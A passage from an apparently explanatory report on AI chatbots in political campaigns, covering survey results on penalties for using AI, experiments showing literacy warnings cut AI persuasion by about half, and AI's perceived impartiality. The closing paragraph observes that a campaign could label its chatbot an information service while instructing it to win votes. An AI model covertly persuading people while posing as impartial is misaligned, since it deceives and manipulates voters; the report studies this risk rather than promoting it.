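| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
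| Threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Using AI lowered people's opinion of the organisation by about half a point. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade to reinforce each other, but found no sign of this. In Britain, using AI did less damage on several measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade.

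The two studies differ on whether a party or campaign loses goodwill by using AI, perhaps because Americans have firm feelings about the Democrats and Republicans but none about an unnamed campaign. A newcomer like Marsh might therefore lose more goodwill than an established party.

However, someone can think a campaign shouldn't use AI and still be convinced by what its chatbot says about the mayor's seat on the health board. Nobody in the outreach experiment talked to an AI, though people were as willing to talk to one as to a human. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on presidential candidates, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their opinions.

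### Labels and warnings

Lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union are moving towards making campaigns disclose their use of AI. Many parties have avoided disclosing it in their images. The outreach experiment gives some idea of what disclosure would do, because everyone in the AI groups knew a chatbot was involved. They thought worse of the campaign, but the experiment didn't test whether they would be harder to persuade.

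A warning does more than a label because it gives people a reason to doubt. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning on 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI model, some participants read that such models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

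Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the AI's position. Warnings reduced this movement by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The reductions were modest in points, at 1.8 in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no significant difference.

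The first experiment included both factual and emotional appeals, and Orchinik and Rand found that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across strategies and topics. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that emotional AI messages bypass people's defences.

The participants read the warning just before the conversation. People who saw it every day might stop noticing it, and a campaign has little reason to display it. The experiments also had no human persuaders, so a similar warning about a canvasser might work just as well. Older research cited by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests that people generally become harder to persuade once they know someone is trying.

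### AI as an impartial or expert source

A chatbot might lose something by acting like a leader. Marsh wants to be mayor, and everything she says about the hospital serves that aim. A chatbot appears to have no aims of its own, and most respondents in the survey that XYZ described saw AI that way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite research in which people accept machines for technical work where they value objectivity, although they expect politics to be different.

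Expertise could help too. The trust questionnaire in vom Kolke's thesis covers a leader's ability, integrity and benevolence. A chatbot that can answer any question about hospital funding might score well on ability, even if nobody thinks it cares about Millbrook. The avatar in that experiment made an emotional plea for sick children, perhaps the role where a machine has least to offer.

Some people may also find a machine easier to talk to. In the British half of the outreach experiment, people responded more favourably to AI the more they usually avoided political conversations. Someone two points above average on the seven-point avoidance scale would have been about 0.3 points more willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human. The American result was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

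The warning experiments offer indirect support for this view. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning made people less persuaded by the conversation but had no significant effect on their trust in generative AI in general, which fell by only 0.8 points out of 100. One possible explanation is that, without the warning, many people took the AI's arguments for a balanced account. If so, much of the AI's persuasiveness came from seeming impartial, as a charismatic leader's comes from conviction and personal history.

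A campaign would find this kind of trust hard to earn honestly, because its chatbot isn't impartial. But people in the outreach experiment felt much less threatened by a conversation meant to inform them than by one meant to persuade them, which gives Marsh's team a reason to call the chatbot an information service while instructing it to win votes.
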